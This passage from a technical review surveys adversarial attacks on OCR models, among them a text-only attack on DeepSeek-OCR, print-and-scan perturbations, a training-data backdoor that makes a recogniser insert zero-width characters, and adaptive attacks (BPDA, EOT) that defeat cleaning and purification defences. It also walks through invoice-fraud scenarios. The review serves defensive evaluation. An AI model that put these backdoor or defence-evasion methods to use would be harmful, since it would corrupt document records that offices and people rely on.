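Sun and colleagues tried to attack DeepSeek-OCR with nothing but its output text. They needed a number for the search to reduce, so they measured the similarity of two strings *a* and *b* as

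$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

where *M* is the total length of the passages that match and the vertical bars denote the length of a string. Identical strings score 1, and strings with nothing in common score 0. An untargeted attack uses the similarity to the clean transcript as its loss. A targeted attack uses 1 − ρ, measured against the text the attacker wants.

The attack then estimates the gradient in nearly the same way as SPSA, which Fronteau and colleagues used on classifiers. The program submits the current image once with a page of random noise added and once with the same noise subtracted, and the difference between the two losses shows which way to change the pixel values. The noise is drawn from a normal distribution, whereas SPSA uses +1s and −1s.

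With four noise patterns, each step takes eight queries, plus one to check the result. Twenty steps take 180 queries, and the first reading of the clean page makes 181. Testing every pixel value separately would be impractical, since a colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has about 3.1 million values and each would need two queries per step.

Sun and colleagues stress that the number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the quality of the gradient estimate does. With four random directions in 3.1 million dimensions, the typical cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about √(4/3,100,000), or 0.001, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The two are almost perpendicular, although Sun and colleagues describe them as aligned.

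Sun and colleagues' step size makes the problem worse. They use Adam, an update rule that rescales the step for each pixel, with a learning rate of 0.03. Adam's first step changes every pixel by about the learning rate, here 7.7 grey levels, and the main budget allowed a change of only 8. This step therefore uses nearly the whole budget in a mostly random direction. The result may not differ much from ordinary noise of the same strength, and they had not yet run their planned comparison with noise.

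### Nine pages and a loop

None of the nine English pages in the pilot met the very strict threshold for a successful attack, which was a similarity of 0.05 or less between the output and the clean transcript. If DeepSeek-OCR had replaced half the characters on a page, the similarity would still have been about 0.5, and the attack would have counted as a failure. The result therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-OCR read the nine pages well.

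The most striking failure was on a demonstration page that Sun and colleagues excluded from the count. The altered page looked much like the original, but the output grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model kept repeating a passage and mixed in parts of its own instructions. Even this page narrowly missed the threshold, with a similarity of 0.057. It is unclear whether the attack caused the loop. Karamolegkou and colleagues saw vision-language readers get stuck on unaltered scans, and Sun and colleagues had not yet submitted their clean pages repeatedly to see how much the output varies without an attack.

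Targeted rewriting failed. The attacks on Chinese pages left the output unchanged, and on another demonstration page the output shrank from 4,182 characters to 1,151 but did not contain the requested phrase.

The similarity measure gives a targeted search little guidance. If the supplier's letter has 2,000 characters and the employee wants to change one, the clean transcript already matches the target at 1,999 of them. The loss starts at 0.0005 and falls only when the OCR system reads that character as the intended one. A change to any other character doubles it. If the aim is to turn "not" into "now", a white-box attacker can watch the probability of "w" rise from 1% to 10% to 40%, but an attacker who sees only the text gets "not" each time.

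DeepSeek-OCR's parameters are public, but Sun and colleagues chose not to use them so that they could imitate an attack on a service that hides its model. Their failure is little evidence of how the model would perform against an attack that uses its gradients.

### Thousands of queries for a few lines

Salaun and colleagues wanted to protect homework, so any damage to the text was enough. They attacked three OCR programs with methods that need only the program's output. RayS gives every pixel a plus or minus sign and finds the lowest strength at which that pattern changes the output. It then flips the signs in one block of pixels at a time and keeps each flip that lets the pattern work at a lower strength. ADBA uses fewer queries by testing two patterns at the same strength and keeping the one that succeeds. A third method, SurFree, never succeeded within its L2 limit.

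ADBA did the most damage. The table gives the character error rate (CER) in per cent on the university assignments at two budgets. The attack altered only selected lines, which the programs read both in isolation and as part of the full page.

| OCR program | Attacked lines alone, 32 grey levels | Attacked lines alone, 64 grey levels | Full page, 32 grey levels | Full page, 64 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
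| EasyOCR | 6.3 | 49.8 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| Tesseract | 6.7 | 48.6 | 5.7 | 7.9 |
| GOT-OCR | 21.4 | 57.9 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

A change of 64 grey levels is a quarter of the brightness range, so readers will see it. GOT-OCR also had trouble with single lines regardless of the attack. It misread about 20% of the characters at a budget of 8 grey levels, while the other two programs misread 4% to 5%.

GOT-OCR's low full-page error on these assignments comes mostly from averaging a few bad lines with many good ones, though Salaun and colleagues credit its use of the surrounding text. Going from 32 to 64 grey levels raised EasyOCR's error by about 44 points on the attacked lines and by 2.4 points on the page, which suggests that those lines made up 5% or 6% of the text. Tesseract's figures give nearly the same share. If GOT-OCR had read the attacked lines as badly on the page as it did when given them alone,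 its full-page error would have risen by about 2 points, close to the actual rise of 1.7.

On a second set of texts, school reading passages, the same calculation predicts a rise of about 1.5 points, but GOT-OCR's full-page error stayed at zero. Something protected it there, either context or the way it resizes a page. But the paper's figures for GOT-OCR are hard to reconcile, since another test gives it an error rate of 30.7% on clean copies of the same assignments.

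These attacks often take thousands of queries, which a teacher can send to Tesseract running on a laptop. The supplier gets no transcript back from the council, so they can only query their own copy of the same program, which they may have to buy. The cheque researchers did this when they licensed the banks' software. Anyone with a copy of an open-source program also has its parameters, so they can use gradients, which are far more efficient than queries alone.

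### Through the printer and the scanner

A printer turns grey pixels into patterns of dots. The scanner then measures the page on its own grid, which never lines up exactly with the original pixels. The page may also come out slightly larger, darker or crooked. An attack that depends on exact pixel values has little chance of working after printing and scanning.

The usual remedy is to compute one alteration that works under many distortions at once. Song and Shmatikov did this with changes of scale. They don't print the objective, but it presumably looks something like

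$$\min_{x'} \ \frac{c}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} L_{\text{CTC}}\big(f(s_j(x')), t'\big) + \|x - x'\|_2^2$$

where each $s_j$ resizes the image by a different amount and the sum averages the loss over all *K* sizes. They also continued the search until the CTC loss was very small. Tesseract was then so confident in the wrong word that some further distortion wouldn't change the output.

They printed the result on A4 paper and scanned it at 72 dots per inch, and Tesseract read "Superiority" in the scan as "inferiority". The L2 distance from the clean image was 14.3, about five times that of their digital examples, and the noise is much easier to see. If they measured the distance on Tesseract's scale from −1 to 1, it is equivalent to changing about 51 pixels from black to white, compared with two in a typical digital example.

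This example is one word, and Song and Shmatikov do not say how many others they printed. The scanning resolution was also unusually low, at 72 dots per inch. An A4 page has about half a million pixels at that resolution, and nearly 9 million at the 300 dots per inch common in offices. A sharper scan might preserve the alteration better, or it might change it in ways the attack was not designed to handle.

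Another obstacle is that Tesseract returns no text for an image it classifies as too noisy. In a test on 500 images of single words, Song and Shmatikov found that it rejected more of them as the perturbation grew. A perturbation strong enough to survive scanning is therefore often too strong for Tesseract to accept. Size isn't the only factor, though. Tesseract rejected a perturbed image of "implicitly" at an L2 distance of 2.34, less than the average for any font tested.

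Rejection protects the council only against targeted attacks. The employee who wants to hide the letter from searches for the supplier's name still succeeds if Tesseract returns nothing for that name. However, software can detect a missing word more easily than a wrong one, because it can look for ink that produced no text.

Printing is less of a barrier for photographs. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered photographs, took pictures of the prints with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier. However, any wrong label counted as success in those attacks, and a strong perturbation is easier to hide in a photograph because it has more texture than a letter.

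*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) considers an attacker who controls the ballot printer. Each altered ballot has to be indistinguishable from an empty one. A ballot seems a better target than a letter because its layout is known in advance and the printer can repeat the same alteration on every copy. The supplier also controls a printer but has to compute a new alteration for every line of text.

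### Corrupting the model

An attacker who can influence the training data can build a weakness into the model. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds training images that contain a small mark, the trigger, and labels them with the output they want. The trained model behaves normally on ordinary pages and gives the attacker's output when the trigger appears. The attacker could also train the whole model and offer it for download.

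*Invisible Threats* (Conti, Farronato and colleagues, 2023) built such a backdoor into Calamari, the line recogniser that *FAWA* attacked with watermarks. The trigger is a patch of a few pixels on or beside the letter "a". When it is present, the model outputs the "a" followed by a zero-width character, which takes up no space on the screen. A clerk who checks the transcript sees the correct word, but a search for "payment" may miss it because the stored word contains an extra character.

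One study trained 60 models on images of lines from Shakespeare, three for each combination of four kinds of trigger and five proportions of altered training images, from none to all. Triggers to the right of the letter worked better than triggers on top of it. Bold type weakened the attack, probably because thick strokes obscure the trigger.

The paper's abstract states that the models produced the invisible characters for around 90% of the altered images, but that figure is the average of two percentages: the share of triggers that the model recognised, and 100 minus the character error rate (CER) after the invisible characters are removed. A model without a backdoor recognises no triggers but still scores about 50%, because it reads the letters correctly. A score of 90% means that the model responded to at least 80% of the triggers.

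More than 60% of the training images had to be altered to reach that score. A supplier who contributes a few invoices to a training set can't alter that many, but someone who publishes a ready-made model can. The result at the highest proportion is also harder to interpret, because if every training image carries the trigger, the model may learn to add the invisible character after every "a", with or without a patch.

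Conti and colleagues did not run the output through other software, relying instead on earlier experiments. In one of these, invisible characters made Google Translate turn "I wanna kill you" into Italian for "I love you". An office that works in English can remove the threat by deleting all zero-width characters from its transcripts, but this would not stop a backdoor that replaced one ordinary word with another.

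Song and Shmatikov tried to corrupt a different part of the workflow, a classifier that learns from OCR transcripts. They altered images of film reviews so that Tesseract would misread them, and put the resulting texts into the classifier's training data. Tesseract produced the intended text with 91.3% accuracy, and training on these texts made the classifier less accurate. The attack had to change 87% of the words in an average review, so anyone who read a transcript would notice, though few people read training data.

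### Why a fraudster might not bother

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, question whether attackers would want to use adversarial examples at all. They argue that an attacker could knock over a stop sign instead of making the subtle changes that researchers often warn could cause a self-driving car to misread it. Knocking the sign over takes no expertise and works in any light.

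They make a similar argument about cheques, which criminals already forge without having to fool a neural network. If an adversarial attack makes the machine misread the amount, a bank teller who looks at the stored image will see the mistake and reverse the payment. A conventional forgery shows the same false amount to the machine and the teller, so it may go unnoticed for longer.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker's altered input must be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. Real attackers usually have more freedom. A supplier who wants an invoice misread can choose its typeface, layout and paper, as long as the result looks like an invoice. The supplier isn't limited to changing a fixed page by at most 8 grey levels.

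Attackers can also exploit ordinary errors by submitting an unaltered input and hoping that the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. The undefended classifiers that Fronteau and colleagues tested misfiled about one in ten unaltered pages. A defence that lowers accuracy on ordinary pages makes this attack easier.

Even crude changes can defeat a model that resists subtle ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a handwritten-digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand small perturbations, drawing a line at a random angle across each image. The digits were still legible, and it took a median of six tries to cause an error. Salaun and colleagues did the most damage to Tesseract in a similar way, with slanted stripes and their other visible distortions. The method needed no queries and raised Tesseract's error rate from 2.3% to exactly 100%,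 the rate an empty transcript would give. However, such pages may not count as adversarial examples, because all four readability experts interviewed for the study found diagonal stripes unreadable.

A sender can also exploit text that people overlook. *Simple Transparent Adversarial Examples* (2021) describes images containing faint text that Google's OCR service reads but people in a hurry miss. Making one takes no programming or machine-learning skill. This is the reverse of an adversarial example, because the OCR service correctly reads text that the person misses, but a dishonest sender might find it just as useful.

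Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's co-authors, disagrees with part of the argument. He points out that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. A supplier who relies on ordinary errors can't choose in advance which invoice the system will misread, or how. Computing an alteration can give the supplier that control, at least if they have the model's parameters.

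### When software acts before anyone looks

Song and Shmatikov respond to this kind of objection by arguing that many systems pass OCR text directly to other software, and nobody is meant to read it. Having people compare the text with the page would defeat the purpose of using OCR. The bank teller in Gilmer and colleagues' example might look at one disputed cheque, but nobody will look at all 50,000 pages in a lawsuit.

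The reply has some merit, but it also weakens the case for subtle changes. If nobody ever looks at an invoice, the supplier can just print 7,400 euros on it. An adversarial example also achieves nothing if a clerk compares every amount with the page before the council pays. Such an example is useful only if a person relies on the page, software acts on the transcript, and no one compares the two until it is too late. An invoice that a manager approves from its image can meet these conditions, and so can an archived letter that a search misses.

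The attacker also gains an excuse in those situations. A supplier whose invoice correctly says 1,400 euros can blame the council's software for paying 7,400, whereas a forger has to explain the forged page. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle changes can give an attacker better deniability and more time before anyone notices. Failed attempts also carry little risk, because the council would probably put them down to bad OCR.

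Criminals alter content to get past automatic systems. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce an example of image spam, where the sender puts an advertisement in a picture designed to evade the spam filter. Conti and colleagues mention a phishing campaign against Microsoft Office 365 users that hid invisible characters in malicious links. Neither case involved a small, computed perturbation of a scanned page. All the successful attacks on OCR discussed so far were researchers' experiments, so they don't show how often anyone has tried such an attack on a working office, or whether the office would have noticed.

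## Cleaning the image before recognition

An office can alter an image before OCR without changing the OCR program. Many offices already do this to straighten pages and remove dirt. It might also stop attacks, because most rely on small changes in brightness, and binarisation, blurring and compression all discard fine detail. But these steps can also erase thin strokes that the program needs, and an attacker who knows how an office cleans its scans can look for changes that survive the cleaning.

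### What a threshold removes

Suppose the council binarises its scans with a threshold of 128 and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels. If they lower a white pixel from 255 to 247, it still comes out white. But lowering a pixel at the edge of a letter from 130 to 122 turns it from white to black in the output, so binarisation magnifies a faint change into the largest one possible.

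With this budget, the attacker can push only pixels between 120 and 135 across the threshold. These pixels occur mostly at the edges of letters, where a scanner pixel that covers half ink and half paper comes out mid-grey, and hardly at all in blank paper or solid ink. If a letter has 100 edge pixels whose brightness is spread evenly over the scale, the attacker can flip about 6 of them. With a budget of 51 levels, they can flip about 40. In the earlier tests on black-and-white images, a single well-chosen flip was often enough to make Tesseract misread a word.

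An attacker who doesn't know the threshold needs larger changes. Lowering the edge pixel from 130 to 127 is enough if the threshold is 128. If the threshold could be anything from 110 to 150, the attacker has to lower the pixel to 109 to be sure, a change of 21 levels instead of 3.

Binarisation can also delete marks that a person sees clearly. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) shows pairs of handwritten digits that people label differently but that become identical after thresholding. Similarly, if the word "not" in the supplier's letter were a mid-grey of 150, the clerk would still read it, but the council's software would turn it white and store "We have received your payment."

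### Digits that recovered

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) made the early case for cleaning in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*. They took 10,000 digits altered with FGSM and 10,000 altered with a variant that follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, all of which the network they tested had misread.

To find out what scanning does to an image, they printed one, scanned it and examined the differences. They then imitated those differences in software. Separately, they binarised the digits with Otsu's method, which chooses a threshold for each image from its own spread of brightness values. The percentages of digits that the network read correctly were:

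| Change before recognition | Unaltered digits | FGSM | Gradient variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Shift by one pixel | 95.0 | 65.3 | 68.3 |
| Random noise | 99.0 | 28.4 | 57.8 |
| Blur | 98.7 | 58.6 | 64.8 |
| Crop and enlarge | 98.4 | 78.3 | 76.2 |
| All four together | 97.7 | 79.7 | 71.3 |
| Binarisation | 98.8 | 99.2 | 99.2 |

Graese and colleagues' results are too narrow to support their conclusion that, for text, adversarial examples are "an academic curiosity, not a security threat". The program that made the FGSM images increased the perturbation only until the network's classification changed, so each image was barely adversarial and almost any disturbance could undo the attack. Even so, about 20% of the FGSM images and 29% of the others still fooled the network after simulated printing and scanning.

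The MNIST digits were also unusually easy to binarise. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (2019) reports that about 82% of their pixels are close to the background value and 8% are close to full ink. MNIST's compilers had already binarised the digits once, so doing it again changed them very little.

Graese and colleagues accept that their argument about scanning doesn't cover someone who submits an image electronically, for example to change the amount paid into their own account. They still considered cheques safe because of binarisation. The later attack on cheque-reading software contradicts that, because it flips whole pixels.

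### Blur, specks and compression

Chen and Xu tried several cleaning steps on their altered lines of Chinese text. Average blur replaces each pixel with the mean of a 2 by 2 block. Gaussian blur uses a weighted mean of a 3 by 3 block, with the most weight on the centre pixel. Median blur uses the middle value of a 3 by 3 block. They also added salt-and-pepper noise, turning 2% of the pixels black or white at random, which might break up a carefully computed pattern, though it isn't cleaning in the ordinary sense. Finally, they tried very heavy JPEG compression, at a quality setting of 20 out of 100.

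For each of three attacks, the table shows the percentage of the 158 sentences that the recogniser transcribed as the attacker's chosen text, and the percentage that it transcribed as it had before the attack. The second figure is 100 minus the percentage of sentences whose transcription the attack changed in any way.

| Cleaning step | Changes anywhere: chosen / unchanged | Inside a watermark: chosen / unchanged | Edges of characters: chosen / unchanged |
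|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 / 6.3 | 60.8 / 38.6 | 87.3 / 12.0 |
| Average blur | 44.3 / 37.3 | 47.5 / 48.7 | 48.7 / 44.9 |
| Gaussian blur | 51.3 / 41.1 | 48.1 / 47.5 | 52.5 / 44.9 |
| Median blur | 2.5 / 0.6 | 1.3 / 1.3 | 2.5 / 3.2 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 4.4 / 0.6 | 3.2 / 1.9 | 3.8 / 1.3 |
| JPEG, quality 20 | 38.6 / 31.0 | 46.2 / 44.9 | 56.3 / 36.1 |

Median blur gave the attacker the lowest success rate of any defence in the table, but the recogniser then got almost every sentence wrong. Chen and Xu report that the blur damaged the text too badly for OCR to work. A vertical stroke one pixel wide fills only three of the nine pixels in a block, so the median is the white of the paper and the filter erases the stroke, while a stroke two pixels wide fills six and survives. Chinese characters pack many thin strokes into a small space. On a sharper scan, where each stroke is several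 pixels wide, the same filter would do much less harm.

Average and Gaussian blur were more useful, but the recogniser still output the attacker's text for about half of the sentences. Blurring most weakened the attack that could change pixels anywhere, possibly because part of that attack's effect came from fine noise in the background. Averaging four pixels reduces a change of 51 levels in one of them to about 13, but it leaves the change intact if the attack has darkened all four by the same amount.

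Cleaning made recognition worse for lines that already had a grey watermark before the attack. Without cleaning, the recogniser transcribed 28.5% of these lines as it had before the attack, compared with 20.9% after average blur and 23.4% after JPEG compression. Chen and Xu also tried inpainting, which replaces a watermark with values from the surrounding pixels, but this also removed the parts of letters that the watermark overlapped. The recogniser then got every sentence wrong, and people couldn't read the text either.

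Chen and Xu don't report how well the recogniser read unattacked sentences after each cleaning step. Without those figures, readers can't tell how many of the remaining errors came from the attack and how many from the cleaning.

### Attacking through the cleaning step

These attacks were also easier to stop because the researchers computed them without accounting for cleaning. An adaptive attack includes the cleaning step in the computation, but binarisation, like JPEG compression, makes the gradient zero almost everywhere.

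Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a simple way around this. Write *g* for the cleaning step and *f* for the model. At the current image $\hat x$, the attack program runs both as usual but ignores the cleaning step when it computes the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)}$$

When computing gradients, the attack program can treat the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged, because a good cleaning step leaves most of the image nearly unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, but the attack still makes progress over many steps. If the cleaning step changes the image a lot, the program can instead compute gradients using a smooth function that resembles the step. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

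When a cleaning step such as random cropping involves chance, an attacker can average the gradient over many random versions of the image, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). Song and Shmatikov used the same idea to make an altered word survive resizing.

Athalye and colleagues bypassed five cleaning methods designed to protect classifiers of photographs, including JPEG compression and reducing the number of brightness levels. Against the strongest of the five, every attacked photograph received the attacker's chosen label, with a typical change of about 13 grey levels. They also examined nine defences from a 2018 conference, most of which were not simple cleaning steps. Seven seemed strong because their gradients were unusable, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

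### CAPTCHAs and the choice of threshold

The adaptive test closest to OCR comes from research on CAPTCHAs, the distorted strings of characters that websites use to keep out automated programs. The website makes the adversarial example, and the program trying to solve the CAPTCHA cleans it. In *A blessing in disguise*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2019) aimed to make images that people could read but such a program could not.

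Their solver blurred each image slightly, binarised it and passed it to a network that read the four characters in sequence. To compute gradients through the binarisation, they replaced it with a smooth curve:

$$s(x') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x' - \tau)/\omega}}$$

The threshold τ was 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and ω, which sets how gradually the curve rises, was 0.05. Pixels far below the threshold come out near 0 and pixels far above it near 1, as in real binarisation. In between, the curve has a slope the attack program can follow. The slope is 5 at the threshold, about 0.35 for a pure white pixel and almost zero for a black one, so the attack mainly changes pixels close to the threshold.

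The table gives the percentages of CAPTCHAs that the solver and people read correctly. The solver cleaned the images in every case.

| Difficulty | Solver, no attack | Solver, attack ignores cleaning | Solver, attack includes cleaning | People, no attack | People, attack includes cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Medium | 91.0 | 58.0 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 65.0 |
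| Hard | 81.0 | 45.0 | 4.0 | 56.0 | 49.0 |

A test without the adaptive attack would have suggested that cleaning protects most easy CAPTCHAs. Under the adaptive attack, the solver could read none of them, while people still read 94%. In a separate test on single characters, random noise steadily lowered people's accuracy but hardly affected the OCR program, so the solver's failure was probably not due to noise alone.

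The attack only had to make the solver misread any one character, and the threshold also made the attack easier. At a threshold of 0.8, or grey level 204, a white background pixel turns black once the attack has darkened it by about 51 levels. With the council's threshold of 128, the attack would have to darken it by 128 levels.

Binarisation defended much better in a test with the threshold halfway up the scale. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked binarised digits with 100 steps of BPDA and a budget of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels. The attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy from 99.2% to zero, but with binarisation the network still read 75.4% of the digits correctly. Their smooth function is the same curve that Zhang and colleagues used, with the same ω, but centred at 0.5. The attack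 on CAPTCHAs had no fixed budget, so the two results are not directly comparable, but the difference in thresholds probably explains part of the gap.

At a budget of 0.3, a pixel can cross the middle of the scale only if it starts between 0.2 and 0.8. Based on the MNIST figures given earlier, that is about 59 of the 784 pixels in a digit. The attacker could not move the remaining pixels, more than 90% of the image, across the middle, yet the attack still succeeded on nearly a quarter of the digits.

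The adaptive result is also well below the results of simpler tests. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports 93% accuracy for a binary filter on the same kind of digits at the same budget, but the attack was the one-step FGSM. It describes the filter as taking almost no effort to add, since the model needs no retraining. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) then showed that an attacker who knows about such a filter can make examples that still fool the classifier after filtering.

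Chen, Wu and colleagues explain that binarisation gives real protection only when the pixel values form two groups so far apart that an attack within the budget can't move a pixel from one to the other. For some images of digits, they proved that no attack within the budget would work. Pictures of clothing have more mid-grey pixels, and binarising these pictures lowered accuracy without an attack from 91.2% to 77.2%. Accuracy under attack was only 38.1%, even though the budget was a third of the one used for digits.

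A crisp black-and-white letter resembles the digits more than the clothing, so binarisation should protect it against faint changes to the background. This protection is more than gradient masking. However, binarisation does little to protect pixels at the edges of letters, and none of these experiments tested it against an adaptive attack on a full line of text. Song and Shmatikov's images failed against OCRopus, but this doesn't show whether binarisation would withstand such an attack, because they had computed the images for Tesseract.

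### Rebuilding the image

Blurring and binarisation apply a fixed rule to every image. Purification instead uses a model trained on clean images to produce a new image that resembles both the submitted one and the clean ones. *Fragile by Design* (2025) names DiffPure as the prominent recent method. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. An office could put a purifier in front of an OCR program without retraining the program.

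Early purifiers did not withstand adaptive attacks well. PixelDefend, which searches near the submitted image for one to which its model assigns a higher probability, scored 46% accuracy on small photographs in its developers' tests. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce this to 9%, with changes of at most 8 grey levels. Another purifier, Defense-GAN, did better on images of digits, and their attack succeeded on only 45% of them.

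They also found adversarial digits that Defense-GAN's own generator could produce. A perfect purifier would leave such a digit unchanged, because it already counts as clean. A similar problem would occur in text if a purifier rebuilt a damaged "t" as a clean but incorrect "w".

### How TopoReformer works

In November 2025 Kumar and colleagues published TopoReformer, a purifier intended for OCR. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. The autoencoder trains only on clean images, and its compressed form is meant to have room for the features clean characters share but not for an attacker's noise.

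What distinguishes TopoReformer from earlier purifiers is an extra term in the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{rec}}(X, \hat X) + \lambda \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|A_X^{\pi_X} - A_Z^{\pi_X}\big\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big\|A_Z^{\pi_Z} - A_X^{\pi_Z}\big\|^2 \right)$$

The first term measures how much the rebuilt images $\hat X$ differ from the originals $X$. In the second term, $A_X$ contains the distances between the images in a training batch, and $A_Z$ contains those between their compressed forms. The symbols $\pi_X$ and $\pi_Z$ select the distances that matter for the overall shape of the batch.

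Suppose a batch has three images, A, B and C, with a distance of 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, and 2.5 between A and C. If we link the images in order of increasing distance, A and B join at 1 and C joins them at 2. The distance of 2.5 adds no new connection, so it is not included in the loss. If the compressed forms of A and B are still 1 apart but those of B and C are 3 apart, the first half of the extra term is ½ × (3 − 2)² = 0.5. The second half makes the same comparison, but uses the distances between the compressed forms to choose the links.

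Kumar and colleagues argue that this preserves the loops and connected strokes that OCR depends on. The formula doesn't directly require an "o" to keep its hole, for example, because it compares whole images with one another, not the parts of a letter. It encourages the autoencoder to keep similar images close together, which may help it resist noise.

A second network, the reformer, adjusts the rebuilt image to suit the classifier. A third network helps by passing the reformer the compressed form of the image. Training the reformer uses the classifier's errors, so the reformer has to be retrained for each classifier, although Kumar and colleagues describe the whole system as independent of the model it protects.

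### What TopoReformer withstood

On MNIST digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack lowered the undefended classifier's F1 score to 30.4% in a weak version and 4.3% in a strong one. With TopoReformer, the scores were 65.9% and 75.2%. It's odd that the defended system did better against the stronger attack. Kumar and colleagues apparently computed these attacks against the classifier alone. If so, an attack that is stronger against the classifier isn't necessarily stronger against the whole system.

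The FGSM and PGD tests on digits are almost uninformative about TopoReformer, because the undefended classifier still scored about 97% at the budgets used, 0.005 and 0.01 (about 1 and 3 grey levels). On handwritten letters, however, PGD at the larger budget lowered the undefended classifier's score to 72.7%, and TopoReformer raised it to 83.8%.

Kumar and colleagues did run adaptive attacks, but only on images of single digits and letters. EOT succeeded on 9.2% of the digits and 28.3% of the letters. BPDA succeeded on 81.1% and 84.5%. When they combined the two, the success rates were 36.6% and 44.3%, well below those of BPDA alone.

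They attribute the differences to the way TopoReformer smooths the model's internal representations. A simpler explanation is that EOT was the wrong attack to use, because it is designed for randomised defences. The weaker results of the other attacks don't offset BPDA's success, since at most 19% of the digits and 16% of the letters withstood every attack. Because TopoReformer consists of neural networks, an attacker may also be able to compute its exact gradients instead of approximating them, which could work even better than BPDA.

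For the OCR test, Kumar and colleagues used the watermark attack *FAWA* on images of computer-generated words. They left out the reformer to keep the system light. The results in per cent were:

| Recogniser | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, purified | Characters correct, no defence | Characters correct, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100.0 | 78.8 | 48.1 | 71.0 |
| Rosetta | 99.8 | 44.1 | 69.7 | 86.0 |
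| STAR-Net | 98.9 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| RARE | 99.9 | 87.7 | 51.3 | 65.2 |
| TRBA | 99.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 | 80.3 |

For four of the five recognisers, most attacks still produced the attacker's chosen word after purification. The paper reports no adaptive attacks on these recognisers, and an attacker who planned for the purifier would probably do better.

The purifier may not have caused the improvement. It didn't work on whole words, so Kumar and colleagues cut each word into characters, padded them to a standard size, purified them one at a time and reassembled the word. Cutting and reassembling could disrupt a watermark pattern by itself, and they report no test of that step without purification. On real scans, where letters touch or break, the cutting would also bring back errors in separating characters, the main weakness of older OCR programs. The recognisers could output only upper-case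 and lower-case letters and a blank symbol, so the test didn't cover amounts or dates.

### What a fair test has to report

A test of a cleaning step should state what the attacker knows and exactly what the step does, including the threshold, the resolution and the order of operations. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test must at least let the attacker query the model and know its design and training method.

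A test of cleaning should report accuracy on unaltered pages, with and without cleaning. For attacked pages, it should report both the share whose recognised text contains the attacker's chosen text and the share whose recognised text contains any error. Randomly altered pages used for comparison should be cleaned in the same way.

At least one attack has to be computed through the cleaning step, with enough iterations that running more no longer improves it. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defence is no more robust if it only makes the attacker's computation take ten seconds instead of one. They also recommend using the best attack for each image instead of the attack with the best average. Suppose the attack with the best average succeeds on 40 of 100 pages, and another succeeds on 30 of the remaining 60. Testing with only the first attack would suggest that 60% of the pages are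 safe, but only 30% withstand both.

The pages should resemble the office's own, because the protection binarisation gives depends on clear contrast between ink and paper. Faded carbon copies or forms on coloured paper may have far more pixels near the threshold than freshly printed type.

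## Adversarial training, detection and human review for OCR

Cleaning changes the page but not the recogniser. An office can also retrain the recogniser on attacked pages, or check its output before anyone acts on it. If an attack were meant to make the supplier's letter come out as "We have now received your payment", the retrained recogniser would have to read the altered page correctly, while a check would have to catch the error even though the sentence is good English.

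### One step of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as two nested problems. For a line recogniser with parameters θ, these are

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,t)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L_{\text{CTC}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, t\big) \Big]$$

The inner problem, the attacker's, is to find the permitted change δ to the line image *x* that most raises the loss on the true text *t*. The outer problem is to find parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average over the training lines.

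A training program alternates between attacking images and updating the recogniser. It takes a batch of, for example, 32 line images and attacks each one with ten steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), using the recogniser's current parameters. It then labels each altered image with the text that a person would read there. An altered image of the supplier's line still gets the label "We have not received your payment of 1,400 euros", even if the recogniser reads it differently. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered batch. The next batch needs new attacks because the recogniser has changed. Each attack step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly 11 times as long.

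In the earlier two-position example, the correct string "b" had a probability of 0.45 and therefore a loss of 0.80. Swapping the probabilities of "a" and "b" at both positions raised the loss to 1.56. Adversarial training reduces this higher loss, whereas ordinary training would reduce the original 0.80.

### Why a string is harder than a class

A document-image classifier trained on RVL-CDIP has 16 possible outputs, while an OCR model can output any string of characters. Song and Shmatikov argue that this larger range of outputs makes it hard to assemble a comprehensive set of adversarial examples for training OCR models.

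That is a problem for anyone preparing the examples in advance. The nested version avoids it because the inner attack only has to make the correct string less likely, so it doesn't need a list of wrong ones. If the worst loss on a line stays below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the correct string has a probability above one half, so no other string can be more likely. That rules out "now" and every other wrong reading, as long as the attack found the worst change and the decoder picks the most likely string.

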